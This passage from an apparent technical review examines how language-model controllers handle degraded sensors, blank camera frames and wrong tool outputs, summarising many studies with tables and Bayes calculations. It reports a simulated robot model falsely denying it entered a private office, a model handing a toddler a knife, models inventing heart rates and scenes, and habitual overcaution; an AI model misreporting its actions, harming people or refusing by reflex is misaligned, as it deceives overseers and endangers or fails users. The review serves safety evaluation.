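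Training a model to resist a mistaken driver could therefore also make it slow to accept a correct warning from a sensor. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. Half of the suggestions were correct, and the models should have accepted those.

Whether language models can read raw motion data depends on the model and the task. Ji, Zheng and Wu (2024) reported in *HARGPT* that GPT-4 recognised activities from such data and beat conventional classifiers. In *SensorLM* (2025), Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.0 did no better than chance on 20 activities. *Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for IMU-based Fine-grained Human Activity Understanding* (2025) tested recognition of handwritten letters from motion data. DeepSeek-R1 got about 3% right without examples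 and at most 59.6% with them.

It works better to train a separate encoder, a network that turns the sensor signal into tokens the language model has learned to use. The model in *SetCon* (2026) did this and picked the right activity out of four 82% of the time on simulated sensor data. *SetCon* also tested the model with sensor tokens swapped in from a different recording. The model named the activity in that recording 59% of the time, about the same as its normal accuracy on that task, so its answers clearly depended on the sensor. A designer can do something similar with less effort by having an ordinary classifier label the motion data and put the label, such as "walking", in the prompt.

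### Why an ignored sensor makes a flag look effective

Suppose the watch has come loose and the software adds "motion sensor: degraded" to the prompt. The user reports sitting, and the model answers "sitting". This answer is little evidence that the model used the flag. The models in the wearable study would almost certainly have given the same answer without it, because they followed a healthy sensor in only 0.3% of activity conflicts. A flag could therefore lower that rate by at most 0.3 percentage points.

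A swap test can show that the flag had no effect, but not whether the model ignored the flag or the sensor. To find out, a tester needs to know how often the model is right with the healthy sensor alone, and how often it follows that sensor when a person disagrees. If either rate is near or below chance, the test reveals little about the flag.

When a system has more than one sensor, discounting the degraded one can even make the outcome worse. On the foggy road, the camera is flagged, the radar detects an object at 41 metres, and the driver says the road is clear. A model that discounts the camera handles the flag correctly, but if it also fails to use the radar reading, it is left with only the driver's mistaken statement, and the car keeps its speed.

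Always trusting the sensor over the person would not be a good rule either. Zhang and colleagues point out that a health monitor should rely on its heart sensor to detect an irregular heartbeat, but on the patient to say how tiring a walk was. They want designers to set such priorities openly for each use. A degradation flag complicates these priorities because it should lower the sensor's priority only while the sensor is degraded. None of the prompts in their study contained such a flag.

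## Does a reliability label change the decision?

To judge whether a model uses a degradation flag well, a designer needs to know how much the flag should change the decision. That depends on the sensor's reading and how degraded the sensor is.

### What a flag should do

Suppose there is a 20% chance of an obstacle on the road before the car takes its camera into account, and the camera then reports "clear". A healthy camera detects 95% of obstacles and raises a false alarm on 5% of empty roads. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an obstacle is there anyway:

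(0.20 × 0.05) / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.01 / 0.77 ≈ 1.3%

A degraded camera that detects only 60% of obstacles, with 40% false alarms, leaves a much larger chance:

(0.20 × 0.40) / (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.60) = 0.08 / 0.56 ≈ 14.3%

A "clear" report lowers the log-odds of an obstacle by 2.9 if the camera is healthy and by 0.4 if it is degraded. The flag should therefore cut the report's weight to about a seventh. Ignoring the camera would leave the chance of an obstacle at 20%, and an estimate above 20% would mean treating "clear" as a sign of an obstacle.

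If the camera reports an obstacle instead, the flag should lower the estimated chance of a real obstacle, from 83% with the healthy camera to 27% with the degraded one. A model that always treats "degraded" as a reason for more caution will therefore adjust its estimate correctly when the camera reports "clear" but wrongly when it reports "obstacle".

The decision changes only if the estimate also crosses a threshold. If the car slows down whenever the chance of an obstacle is above 10%, the flag should change the decision after "clear" but not after "obstacle", where both estimates (83% and 27%) are above 10%. A one-word flag also leaves out the detection and false-alarm rates, so the model has to estimate how bad the camera is. A tester can therefore check the direction of the change in the model's estimate but not its exact size.

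### The flag-swap test

The flag-swap test, which repeats a scene with only the flag changed, works best when two sensors disagree and the flag moves from one to the other. Suppose the camera reports "clear" and the radar reports an obstacle. Both have the error rates above when healthy and when degraded, and their errors are independent. The correct estimates, again starting from 20%, are:

| Flag on | Chance of an obstacle | Slow down if above 10% | Stop if above 50% |
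|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | Yes | No |
| Camera | 76% | Yes | Yes |
| Radar | 2% | No | No |
| Both | 20% | Yes | No |

Moving the flag from the camera to the radar should reverse the decision at either threshold. For the lower threshold, the size of the effect is:

flag effect = share of "slow down" with the camera flagged − share of "slow down" with the radar flagged

A model that always relies on the unflagged sensor scores 100 percentage points, and a model that ignores the flag scores 0. A model that slows down whenever the prompt contains "degraded" also scores 0, because both versions of the prompt contain the word. If the test instead switched one flag on and off, that model would appear to use the flag well.

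Models sometimes change their answers even when the prompt stays the same, so the test needs a baseline. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, gave GPT-4o 50 questions with known answers, then repeated them with only the labels of the answer options changed. It got 39 right each time, but 11 answers changed, five from right to wrong and five from wrong to right. An exact repeat of the original prompt changed four answers. A tester who counts changed decisions should therefore subtract the number that change on an exact repeat. The signed flag effect is less sensitive to this problem because random changes in opposite directions tend to cancel out, but it can also hide real changes that cancel out.

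### Naming the better source and relying on it

The closest published equivalent of a flag swap is in *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang and colleagues, October 2026; a different group from the one behind the wearable study), which swaps observers' track records. In a typical scenario, two observers disagree about whether a binder is in the upper or lower cabinet. One was right in seven of eight earlier cases and the other in four of eight.

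The table gives results for eight of the 13 models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The last three columns show how much the models' choices shifted, in percentage points, when the researchers changed the track records, the quality of the current evidence or the order of the text.

| Model | Named the better source | Track records | Evidence quality | Text order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
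| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.8 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 2.5 | 43.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 48.8% | 4.7 | 15.1 | 14.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 9.2 | 13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 8.7 | 2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 12.0 | 5.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 7.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 |

Failure to recognise the better source doesn't explain the small track-record effects. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the scenarios in which a model correctly named the better source both times, the effect was still 6.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 33.1 for Claude Opus 4.7.

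Models probably should show a large effect here. With two possible answers, an observer who is right four times in eight is no better than a coin toss, so the other observer's track record favours that observer's answer by 7 to 1. But each scenario also includes a trusted record from two hours earlier, and a model that relied only on that record would show no effect.

A newer model is not always more responsive to the flag than its predecessor. GPT-6 Sol responded far more than GPT-5.4, but Qwen3.8-27B responded less than Qwen3.6-27B, which scored 4.0. A designer who replaces the model in a controller should therefore repeat the flag-swap test, even if the new model scores higher on everything else.

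The order of evidence in a prompt can matter more than its reliability. Changing which part of the evidence came first shifted Qwen3.5-27B's answers by 43.7 points, and the model tended to favour whatever came last. In a car, a model like this might follow the radar because the radar's line comes after the camera's in the prompt. A flag-swap test should therefore run every scene with the sensors in both orders.

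### Damaged evidence

A degradation flag describes a sensor's current state rather than its past performance, so the evidence-quality column in the table is a closer comparison than a track record. The largest effect in that column, about 15 points, came from InternVL3.5-8B, which could not reliably identify the better source. Among the five proprietary models, the effect was between 4.8 and 12.0 points.

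Zhang and colleagues used written descriptions of evidence, with no real images or sound, and varied quality by describing damage to the part that identifies the object. In one scenario, the good version described a photograph showing a binder's whole tag, while the poor version's photograph showed only the first part of the tag, although the binder's location was still visible. Other scenarios used a shortened log entry, a partly masked document or an audio clip with the end missing.

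Most of the strong models detected the damage. Qwen3.8-27B, GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol were right every time on a question that combined the quality of the evidence with its source. But GPT-6 Sol's choices shifted by only 4.8 points when the quality changed. In the same set of scenarios, they shifted by 94.3 points when the researchers lowered both sources' track records from seven in eight to four in eight. So a model can respond much more to one kind of reliability information than to another.

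The small effects may be partly reasonable. Half a tag can still leave little doubt about which binder is in the photograph, and the damage, unlike fog on a camera, never affected the reading itself. Both sources also had the same quality in every condition, so no model had to choose between a clear photograph and a damaged one, which is usually the choice that matters with a degradation flag. Comparing a flagged sensor directly with an unflagged one could well produce a larger effect.

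### Telling the model how to use the label

Adding a rule to the prompt can make a model use information it had ignored. Zhang and colleagues tested this on three Qwen models with all 500 of their scenarios, inserting extra text just before the final question. One version restated the relevant facts in prose, and another listed them in a ledger organised by source. A third combined the ledger with a rule to consider each source's past reliability, the quality of the current evidence, whether reports were independent and when events happened. The rule gave no numerical weights and did not favour either answer. The control was irrelevant text about as long as the ledger.

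The table shows how far choices moved, in percentage points, when the track records changed places.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text added | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Facts restated in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Facts restated as a ledger | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Ledger and rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

The rule added 39.2 points in one 27-billion-parameter model and 47.2 in the other, compared with the ledger alone. Restating the facts also helped both models, but organising them as a ledger made no clear difference. The 9-billion-parameter model did not use the track records in any version, although the rule made it respond more to whether two reports came from independent evidence.

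The rule increased the effect of current evidence quality much less, even though it explicitly mentioned quality. In the two larger models, this effect was 2.8 and 2.0 points with the original prompt, 10.7 and 10.4 with the ledger, and 16.0 and 14.0 with the rule. If flags behave like quality descriptions, a general instruction to "consider sensor quality" may not be enough.

The researchers did not try the rule on Qwen3.8-27B. In a separate test, adding each source's exact number of correct reports to the prompt raised the effect from 0.3 to 21.7 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 4.7 to 23.0 in Qwen3.6-27B. The effect stayed at zero in Qwen3.8-27B, so a prompt that works on one model can fail on a newer one from the same family.

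An ordinary accuracy test would not have detected this. When Zhang and colleagues added a trusted record that determined the answer, the three Qwen models were right every time, with every version of the prompt. A controller tested only on scenes where one healthy sensor is enough to determine the answer could also score perfectly without using its flags.

### A stated accuracy of 25%, or zero

Some health monitors output a score instead of a word, so a designer might write "camera reliability: 25%" in the prompt. The best evidence on how models treat such percentages comes from an experiment in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, which gave two small models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, four-option questions with hints. Each prompt described the source of the hint as right with probability r and otherwise picking one of the three wrong options at random.

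Bayes' rule gives the correct response. If the option the source names is right, the source names it with probability r. If another option is right, it names this one with probability (1 − r)/3. Dividing the first probability by the second and taking the logarithm gives the amount by which the log-odds of the named option should change:

shift = ln(3r / (1 − r))

At r = 5%, the shift is −1.85, which divides the odds by about six. At 25%, which is chance level, the shift is zero. At 90%, it is 3.30, which multiplies the odds by 27.

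| Stated accuracy | Correct shift | Gemma 4 E2B | Qwen 3.5 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Minus infinity | 1.72 | 2.00 |
| 5% | −1.85 | 1.52 | 2.53 |
| 25% | 0 | 1.59 | 2.70 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 1.61 | 2.89 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 1.68 | 3.30 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 1.91 | 3.99 |

Both models reacted mostly to the presence of a prediction and only slightly to its stated accuracy. At every stated accuracy, they moved towards the option the prediction named. When the stated accuracy was 25%, the prediction raised the average share of answers choosing that option from 49% to 72% in Gemma and 85% in Qwen. As stated accuracy rises from 5% to 95%, the correct shift in log-odds grows by 5.89, but Qwen's grew by only 1.46 and Gemma's by 0.40.

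At 95%, Qwen's shift was almost exactly right. A designer who tested the model only with a healthy sensor would conclude that it weighs evidence very well and discover the problem only after the sensor degraded.

Saying in words that an answer was wrong had more effect than giving a low accuracy rate for the prediction. When a professor in the prompt thought the answer was "not (X)", the log-odds of X fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. The two results are not directly comparable, because this test used a larger set of questions and a more authoritative source. "Not (X)" also rules out X directly, whereas with a 5% accuracy rate the model has to work out that the prediction counts against X.

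Warnings about a suggestion's source reduced its influence but did not eliminate it. When the prompt attributed the suggestion to a malicious actor who was trying to mislead the model, the suggested option still gained 0.44 in both models, enough to raise a 50% chance to 61%. The gain was at least 2 when the prompt attributed the same suggestion to the user's dog. In another test, the researchers put a hint inside a retrieved document and added an explicit warning not to trust it. The warning reduced the shift by one to two units but left it clearly above zero. A flag that reads "camera degraded, do not trust" could likewise reduce a model's reliance on the camera without eliminating it.

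Measuring these shifts required hundreds of answers per question, which limited the study to models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Larger models may handle percentages much better. GPT-6 Sol responded perfectly to track records of seven in eight and four in eight, which suggests that at least some do, but choosing the better of two sources is easier than giving a single source the correct weight.

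Words such as "low", "medium" and "high" could be a compromise between a yes/no flag and a percentage. *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attached such labels to retrieved documents, which older models with 7 to 12 billion parameters then used to answer questions. Mistral 7B's accuracy on one set of questions rose from 43% to 50%. The method also ran the model several times with different credibility estimates and kept the answer that agreed best with the others, so the gain from the labels alone is unknown.

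A second version of the method multiplied the model's attention to each document, roughly how strongly the document feeds into the model's calculations, by the document's credibility score, so it didn't rely on the model to interpret a label. This raised accuracy on the same questions to 48%. As in sensor fusion, the designer has an explicit number to set. However, the method requires access to the model's internals, and reducing attention to a document doesn't give it a known weight in the decision.

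### When the model knows that a tool is wrong

Like a faulty software tool, a degraded sensor can send the model a wrong result in a format that looks normal. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) gave 12 models wrong results in eight subjects, including arithmetic, logic, physics and genetics. In one example, a calculator returns 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127.

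The researchers separately tested whether a model could solve a problem, whether it could judge a proposed answer, and whether it used that answer when solving the problem. The gap between judging and using was largest on the logic puzzles. Each puzzle was a list of true/false conditions that an answer had to satisfy, so checking an answer was far easier than finding one. Qwen3-32B rejected every wrong answer when asked to check it, but adopted every one when asked to solve the puzzle. Each of the 12 models adopted between 93% and 100% of the answers it had rejected.

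This gap may exist partly because the models lacked alternatives. Ministral-3B, for example, solved only 2.6% of the puzzles unaided, so it rarely had a better answer to give. A model controlling a car usually does have a safe alternative, such as slowing down. But the gap also appeared in physics and molecular biology. When the models could check answers reasonably well, they adopted 42% to 99% of the wrong answers they had rejected.

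The experiments on the models' internals also suggest that a model can contain information that has little effect on its answers. In the arithmetic problems, a wrong answer is easy to rule out if its last digit is wrong. In 84% of cases, Kawada and Kellis could tell from the internal state of Llama 3.1 8B whether the last digit was right, but changing that part of the state hardly affected the model's answers. In Gemma 4 E4B, they could tell in only 75% of cases, but similar changes raised the share of wrong answers it accepted from 37% to 53%. When a model reports a flag correctly and then ignores it, the flag could likewise be present in its internal state without affecting its decision.

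Attributing an answer to a tool made it more persuasive. In all nine models that did the full arithmetic tests, wrong answers had more influence when they came from a tool than when they came from a user. Even within a user's message, "my calculator showed" was more effective than "I believe". Kawada and Kellis describe the result with a formula that compares the proposed answer with the correct one:

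final log-odds = w × initial log-odds + push from the new evidence

The initial log-odds express the model's preference before it receives the tool's result. For a reasoner following Bayes' rule, w would be 1, because new evidence adds to what the reasoner already knows. The measured values of w were 0.30 to 0.85 for a user's message and 0.00 to 0.44 for a tool's output. If a model initially favours the correct answer by 9 to 1 and w is 0.2, that preference shrinks to about 1.6 to 1 before the formula adds any push from the tool.

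This looks like the opposite of authority inversion, where models followed the user over the sensor. A likely reason is that the calculator gave a finished answer, while the wearable gave motion figures that the models could barely interpret. "Camera: no vehicle detected" is much more like the calculator's output. If this explanation is right, a degraded camera could strongly influence the model's decision by default, and the flag would have to counteract that influence.

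A model was also more likely to accept a wrong result if it already tended to make the same mistake. Gemma 4 31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65% of the time and other, similar wrong answers 6% of the time. A driving equivalent would be a blind camera that reports an empty lane. Lanes are usually empty, so that report would match the model's prediction and be harder to reject than an absurd one.

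More reasoning helped in one case. On the science problems, Gemma 4 31B adopted 93% of wrong answers when it had no room to write out its work. When it did have room, it adopted 45% in its shortest responses and 21% in its longest. But ten of the 12 models wrote very little, typically no more than 33 of the 4,096 tokens allowed. Fast controllers may not have time to write more. ENWAR 3.0, for example, has 300 milliseconds for a complete cycle.

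A bad source can mislead a model even when the prompt also contains correct information. Satla and Nagaraj had models navigate 96 grid maps with every reward visible, so the models could have planned the route themselves. Misleading directions still lowered the success rate by 18.75 points for Command A and 13.5 for GPT-4.1-mini, compared with no directions. Similarly, a wrong camera reading may mislead a model even when the prompt includes a correct radar reading.

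### "Do not use radar"

Most of this evidence comes from written reports, quiz hints and software tools rather than from instruments. Kawada and Kellis varied where an answer came from and how the prompt described it, but their main experiments did not attach a reliability label. Direct tests of sensor flags are rare, and the published results for ENWAR 3.0 include no version with the flags removed or reversed. Advice on how to word a sensor flag is therefore an inference from other kinds of text.

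Two findings suggest that a direct instruction, such as "do not use radar", should work better than "radar reliability: 25%". An explicit rule greatly increased the use of track records in two models, and "not X" moved small models in the right direction when low percentages did not. An instruction also leaves the model with less to work out. To use the percentage, the model has to know what counts as chance for this sensor, turn the number into a weight and apply that weight to the reading.

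The distrust warnings reduced a source's influence without removing it, so a model told "do not use radar" might comply in most scenes but still lean towards the radar's answer when that answer is plausible. A designer can check for this by keeping the instruction in the prompt and changing only the radar reading. If the decisions change, the radar still affects them.

Telling the model to ignore a sensor also discards any information the sensor still provides. With the degraded camera from the start of this section, the loss is small, because ignoring "clear" raises the estimated chance of an obstacle from 14.3% to 20%. The loss is larger when the flag is false, because the correct estimate with a healthy camera is 1.3%. If a third of the flags are false, as in the earlier example of a 99% accurate detector, the car will often slow down unnecessarily.

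When the error rates are known, ordinary code can do the calculation and put the result in the prompt, for example "chance of an obstacle, allowing for the degraded camera: 14%". The model then has to decide only what to do about a 14% risk, not how much to trust the camera. This too is an inference and needs its own swap test, in which the tester changes 14% to 1% and checks whether the car keeps its speed.

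## Invented readings, misread scenes and false accounts

A model that obeys an instruction to ignore a sensor still has to give an answer, and it may fill the gap with something it made up. Suppose a language model runs a warehouse robot and writes reports on its work. Four kinds of error can look alike in those reports:

- Inventing a value: the battery thermometer sends no reading, and the model reports 24 °C.
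- Describing a scene the camera could not show: something covers the lens, and the model reports a clear aisle.
- Drawing a physical conclusion the data do not support: the motor's current rises, and the model reports a worn bearing, although a heavier load would have the same effect.
- Giving a false account: the robot hits a shelf, the bump sensor records the impact, and the model reports a run without contact.

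The false account is dishonest only if the model knew or suspected that the robot had hit something. Otherwise, it is an honest mistake. A designer could not tell which of these errors to fix from a single hallucination score, like the one in the water-tank studies.

### A wristband that always has a heart rate

*LLM-Enhanced Wearables for Comprehensible Health Guidance in LMICs* (Ahsan, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) describes Guardian Angel, a wristband designed for low- and middle-income countries with about $13 worth of parts. It tracks pulse and blood oxygen by shining light into the skin, and also measures movement and temperature. Cheap sensors give noisy signals, and conventional software usually reports nothing when a signal fails its quality checks. The designers wanted a record without gaps, so they sent each four-second burst of 664 numbers to GPT-4o mini.

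The prompt instructs the model to give the heart rate and blood oxygen values "you think it represents" and to return "N/A" if the data are invalid, but does not define "invalid". In a test on 1,003 segments of public recordings, the model never returned "N/A". It returned numbers even for the roughly 300 segments that conventional software had rejected.

| | Conventional software | GPT-4o mini |
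|---|---|---|
| Segments with a heart rate and blood oxygen value | 70.3% | 100% |
| Average heart rate error, beats per minute | 22.5 | 12.0 |
| Average blood oxygen error, percentage points | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Correct activity (sitting, walking or running) | 32.8% | 38.5% |

The model had smaller errors than the software, but the software was a weak baseline. Its estimates were off by 22.5 beats per minute on average, even counting only signals that passed its own checks. The model's error of 12 beats per minute is also large for a four-second signal. A heart at 75 beats per minute beats five times in four seconds, and counting one extra beat would give 90.

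The blood oxygen result is even less informative. All 22 people in the recordings were healthy, and healthy people's blood oxygen mostly stays between 95% and 100%, so a program that always output 97% would rarely be off by more than three points. Ahsan and colleagues do not compare the model with such a program. They also do not report the model's error on the rejected segments alone, where it was most likely to produce invented readings.

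The same prompt includes a request for a sentence on what the wearer might be doing, which encourages the third kind of error. The model chose the right activity 38.5% of the time, compared with about 33% for random guessing among the three options. A sentence such as "the user is probably out for a run" would usually have been based on very little evidence.

Ahsan and colleagues describe the wristband as a wellness aid, not a medical instrument, and present the 100% as coverage rather than accuracy. The twenty students who used the system for four days may not have made that distinction. Their average trust in AI rose from 3.25 to 3.80 on a five-point scale, and one, shocked to be told of a high heart rate, concluded, "My judgment is quite wrong." The accuracy test used other people's recordings, so nobody knows how often the figures sent to the students were right.

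The obvious fix is to run the quality checks in ordinary code and ask the model for a heart rate only when a burst of sensor data passes them. A designer who wants to keep the prompt could at least test it on a few bursts from a wristband lying on a table, since any heart rate the model returns for those is invented.

### Describing a picture that isn't there

When a camera fails, a model can make up a whole scene. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested 12 vision-language models on DriveBench, a set of 20,498 questions about road scenes. They damaged the images in 15 ways, including fog, rain, water on the lens and lost frames. On questions about how the car would move next, people's scores fell from 69.5 on clean images to 54.1 on damaged ones, while GPT-4o's fell only from 45.4 to 44.3.

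This looks like robustness until the picture is completely black. The table gives accuracy on three-option multiple-choice questions about how other road users were moving, so guessing would score about 33%.

| | Clean picture | Black picture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0% | 50.0% |
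| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |

Four of the six models did about as well without the images as with them. The questions helped them by naming the camera and giving the object's position in the frame, which is often enough to guess which way a car is heading. LLaVA-1.5 13B did not need those details, since it answered "going ahead" however the images were damaged.

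Qwen2-VL 72B had the worst score in the table, but it may have behaved best. With black pictures it scored below chance, which is more likely to come from declining to answer than from guessing. Its score on open-ended questions about what other road users would do next also fell from 49.4 to 5.6. If a test gives no credit for "I cannot see", models can score higher by making up an answer.

These models date from 2024, but newer ones have the same problem. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 about pictures without attaching them. On average, the models described details of the missing picture without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. Adding the kind of instructions testers commonly use raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

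The invented details included specific car number plates, and they were not always reassuring. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from medical images that did not exist, it named diseases more often than it answered "normal". A driving model with a dead camera could therefore invent an obstacle as well as an empty road, depending on what the question suggests.

Partial damage is harder to interpret. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) randomly deleted three quarters of the tokens that represent a picture and asked two small models whether particular objects were present. Accuracy fell by only about 3%. But the remaining tokens were scattered over the whole picture, so most objects probably left some trace in them, whereas a blob of mud can remove one corner completely.

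### A black frame and no frame at all

Some recent models notice when an image is blank. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, gave nine open models 1,000 questions each, replacing the real images with black ones. Their published counts imply that the models answered as if they could see something in about 47% of cases, but the rate varied widely between models. Two Qwen3-VL models refused to answer or pointed out the black image in 93% to 98% of cases, while Pixtral 12B gave an answer in 72%.

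For every model, a simple classifier identified black pictures from the internal state with at least 99% accuracy. So a failure to register the blank did not cause the invented answers. Hong and Quan caution that the signal may have played no part in the answer, much like the last-digit signal in Kawada and Kellis's arithmetic test.

In the largest group of invented answers, 28.1% of all cases, the blank image changed the model's probabilities, but the model still made up an answer. Human reviewers found that 80% of these answers gave no hint that the picture was blank, so an operator reading those would have no reason to check the camera.

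The share of such answers rose from 25.5% in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to 40.1% in the 72-billion-parameter version. Hong and Quan compressed the larger model to fit it on one processor, so size may not be the only cause. The problem almost disappeared in the newer Qwen3-VL generation, which suggests that training matters more than size.

That success did not carry over to a test with no picture. In *OneScene-Bench* (2026), Qwen3-VL 32B and two other models each answered all 1,300 questions without once indicating that visual input was needed. Gemma 4 31B refused 293 of 300 questions about spatial relations but only 21 of 700 about counting, so a model that detects a missing picture on one kind of question may not do so on another.

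The two tests used different questions and prompts, which could explain much of the difference in their results. Another possible reason is that a model can describe a black frame, but a missing frame leaves nothing in the input to describe. A camera with a covered lens keeps sending dark frames, while one with a broken cable sends none, so a designer should test the model with both. Software that receives no frame should put "camera: no image received" in the prompt instead of leaving the camera out.

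### Does it help to name the damage?

DriveBench comes close to testing a degradation flag on a camera. Xie and colleagues asked the multiple-choice questions again, this time mentioning the damage, as in a question about the important objects "in the snowy day". GPT-4o's accuracy fell for 14 of the 15 kinds of damage, and by an average of 8.0 points across all 15. LLaVA-NeXT's average fell by 19.6 points. LLaVA-1.5 13B's rose by only 0.6 points, which is expected because it gives the same answer every time.

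Naming the damage changes most models' answers, but the fall in accuracy does not show whether the change is good. In some of the new responses, the model stated that the picture was too damaged to tell how the object was moving. The scoring counts this as wrong, the same as a false description, although it is much more useful to a planner that also has radar. A model can also decline too readily when the picture is still good enough. It would help to give credit for declining when people can't answer either, and to add clean pictures with the same warning to test whether a model declines because of the warning rather than the picture.

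Asadi and colleagues found a similar effect with no image. On the same questions, GPT-5.1 got more right when the prompt let it assume that an image was there than when the prompt stated that there was none and asked for a best guess. Stating that the image was missing seems to have made the model more cautious and so lowered its score.

How well a model recognised image damage poorly predicted whether it would use that knowledge. When Xie and colleagues asked directly what was wrong with the picture, LLaVA-1.5 13B identified motion blur 79.8% of the time and bad weather 61.6% of the time, compared with 34.3% and 57.2% for GPT-4o. But only GPT-4o's driving answers changed when the question mentioned the damage. This is mildly encouraging for degradation flags, because the detector recognises the damage and the model only has to respond to the flag.

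The evidence is a limited guide to how flags affect models. A phrase inside a question is more prominent than a field such as "camera_quality" among dozens of readings, and results from a 2024 model are a weak basis for predicting how its successors would respond. DriveBench also used only camera images, so it could not measure whether a model would rely on a second sensor after a warning, which is the useful response when one is available.

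### A knife for a toddler

A written scenario such as "a toddler asks the robot for a knife" already identifies the people and objects involved. A robot has to identify the toddler and the knife from its camera images before it can judge whether the request is safe.

In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tested five Claude models without that help. They put the models through six everyday situations, first as text and then in control of a simulated robot. In text, the models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless. In the simulator, Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. In 62 of 100 runs, Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office despite knowing or suspecting that it had.

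Bhamidipaty and colleagues attribute the worse behaviour in the simulator to the models often failing to understand their environment. This can explain why a model would deliver a knife to a toddler, since a model that mistakes the toddler for an adult, or does not notice who is waiting, has no reason to refuse. Better vision would fix that problem without any change to the model's values. The count of 30 alone does not show in how many runs the model misread the scene and in how many it recognised the toddler and delivered the knife anyway.

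The office denials belong to the fourth kind of error, and misperception cannot fully explain them, because the model at least suspected the truth. A robot that has lost track of its position may still be unsure which room it was in, and its honest report would then be "I may have entered the office". Better position data would turn some of these suspicions into knowledge, but it would not make the model report them.

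Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to bring out failures, and they warn that the figures do not reflect real-world rates. With only a hundred runs, both figures also have a margin of error of about nine points either way. The comparison between text and simulator is more useful than either figure. A designer who has tested a model only on written descriptions of hazards knows little about how it will act on camera images.

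*Look Before You Jump In* (2026), a simulated test of household hazards, found that agents often called a baby a doll and carried on with the task unless the prompt told them that the scene was real. The agents were right in one sense, since there was no real baby, so the testers added "This is a real home and everything in the images is real" to the instructions. Without such an instruction, a tester can't tell whether a model misread the picture or correctly recognised a simulation.

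Misperception is not always the main problem. In *SayDo* (2026), another comparison of text with robot control, the models mostly noticed the hazard, but some open-weight models still had very different rates of unsafe actions in the two settings. GPT models and, to a lesser degree, Claude Fable 5.2 had a different weakness. Their behaviour in harmless scenes, and in scenes with a safe alternative, suggested that they responded to certain kinds of scene with habitual caution, like a car that stops whenever any sensor has a flag, more than they reasoned about the particular scene.

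The two robot studies may disagree because they used different models, scenes and simulators. Their findings point to different remedies. A model that fails to detect the hazard needs better perception, but more sensor data will not help if the model detects the hazard and acts anyway. For that case, *SayDo* suggests a monitor that checks each action, such as pouring a liquid or putting an object down, against the records before the robot carries it out.

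### Checking an account against something else

A model's own report is weak evidence of what it sensed or did. For actions, a log that the model cannot edit is better evidence. A position record would show whether a robot entered an office, and a motor log would show whether its gripper closed on a knife.

Checking which input a model relied on is harder, because no log records it. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) describes a method that would suit sensors. Testers give a model two inputs, such as a picture and a text, and ask which one its answer rests on and what it would have answered from each alone. They then withhold one input in separate runs. For the foggy road, a tester would ask the model what it would decide without the camera, then delete the camera's line and run the scene again. If the model wrote "I relied on the radar" but its decision changes without the camera's line,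 its account was wrong.

The deletion has to be complete. In two of that study's three datasets, the researchers removed the missing input from the task description as well as from the data, so that no mention of it would reveal the gap. A prompt that still begins "You have a camera and a radar" would instead test whether the model notices that a reading from one of them is missing.

### What a flag could have prevented

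A flag can help with an invented value or scene when a sensor fault is the cause and a detector can find it. A covered lens is easy to detect from the picture alone. The wristband's rejected segments are an even clearer case, because the conventional software already had quality checks that could have supplied a flag. The model might still have ignored that flag, since it never used the "N/A" it was offered.

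The flag also has to be accurate. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) found in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* that three small language models often gave wrong answers with high confidence after reading a misleading passage, including to questions they had usually answered correctly without it. The questions tested general knowledge, but a false flag such as "camera: normal" attached to a black frame could similarly make a model more likely to describe a clear road.

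No flag appears when the sensor is healthy, even if the model misreads the data. A sharp picture of a baby passes every check for blur, brightness and lost frames, but the model can still call the baby a doll. It can also calculate the wrong heart rate from a clean pulse signal, or wrongly attribute a correctly measured motor current to a bearing fault. Catching these errors requires a separate check of the model's interpretation, such as a conventional person detector for the baby or a peak-counting program for the pulse.

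A degradation flag does not prevent a model from giving a false account of its actions, and could even supply an excuse. Suppose a robot's camera is flagged as degraded for two seconds of a ten-minute trip that includes a private office. The model controlling the robot could then report, "The camera was degraded, so I cannot confirm which rooms I entered," which would sound careful and honest. But the flag's timestamps show that it covers only two seconds, and the position log shows where the robot was for the rest of the trip.

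## Stated confidence, and the choice to act, check or ask

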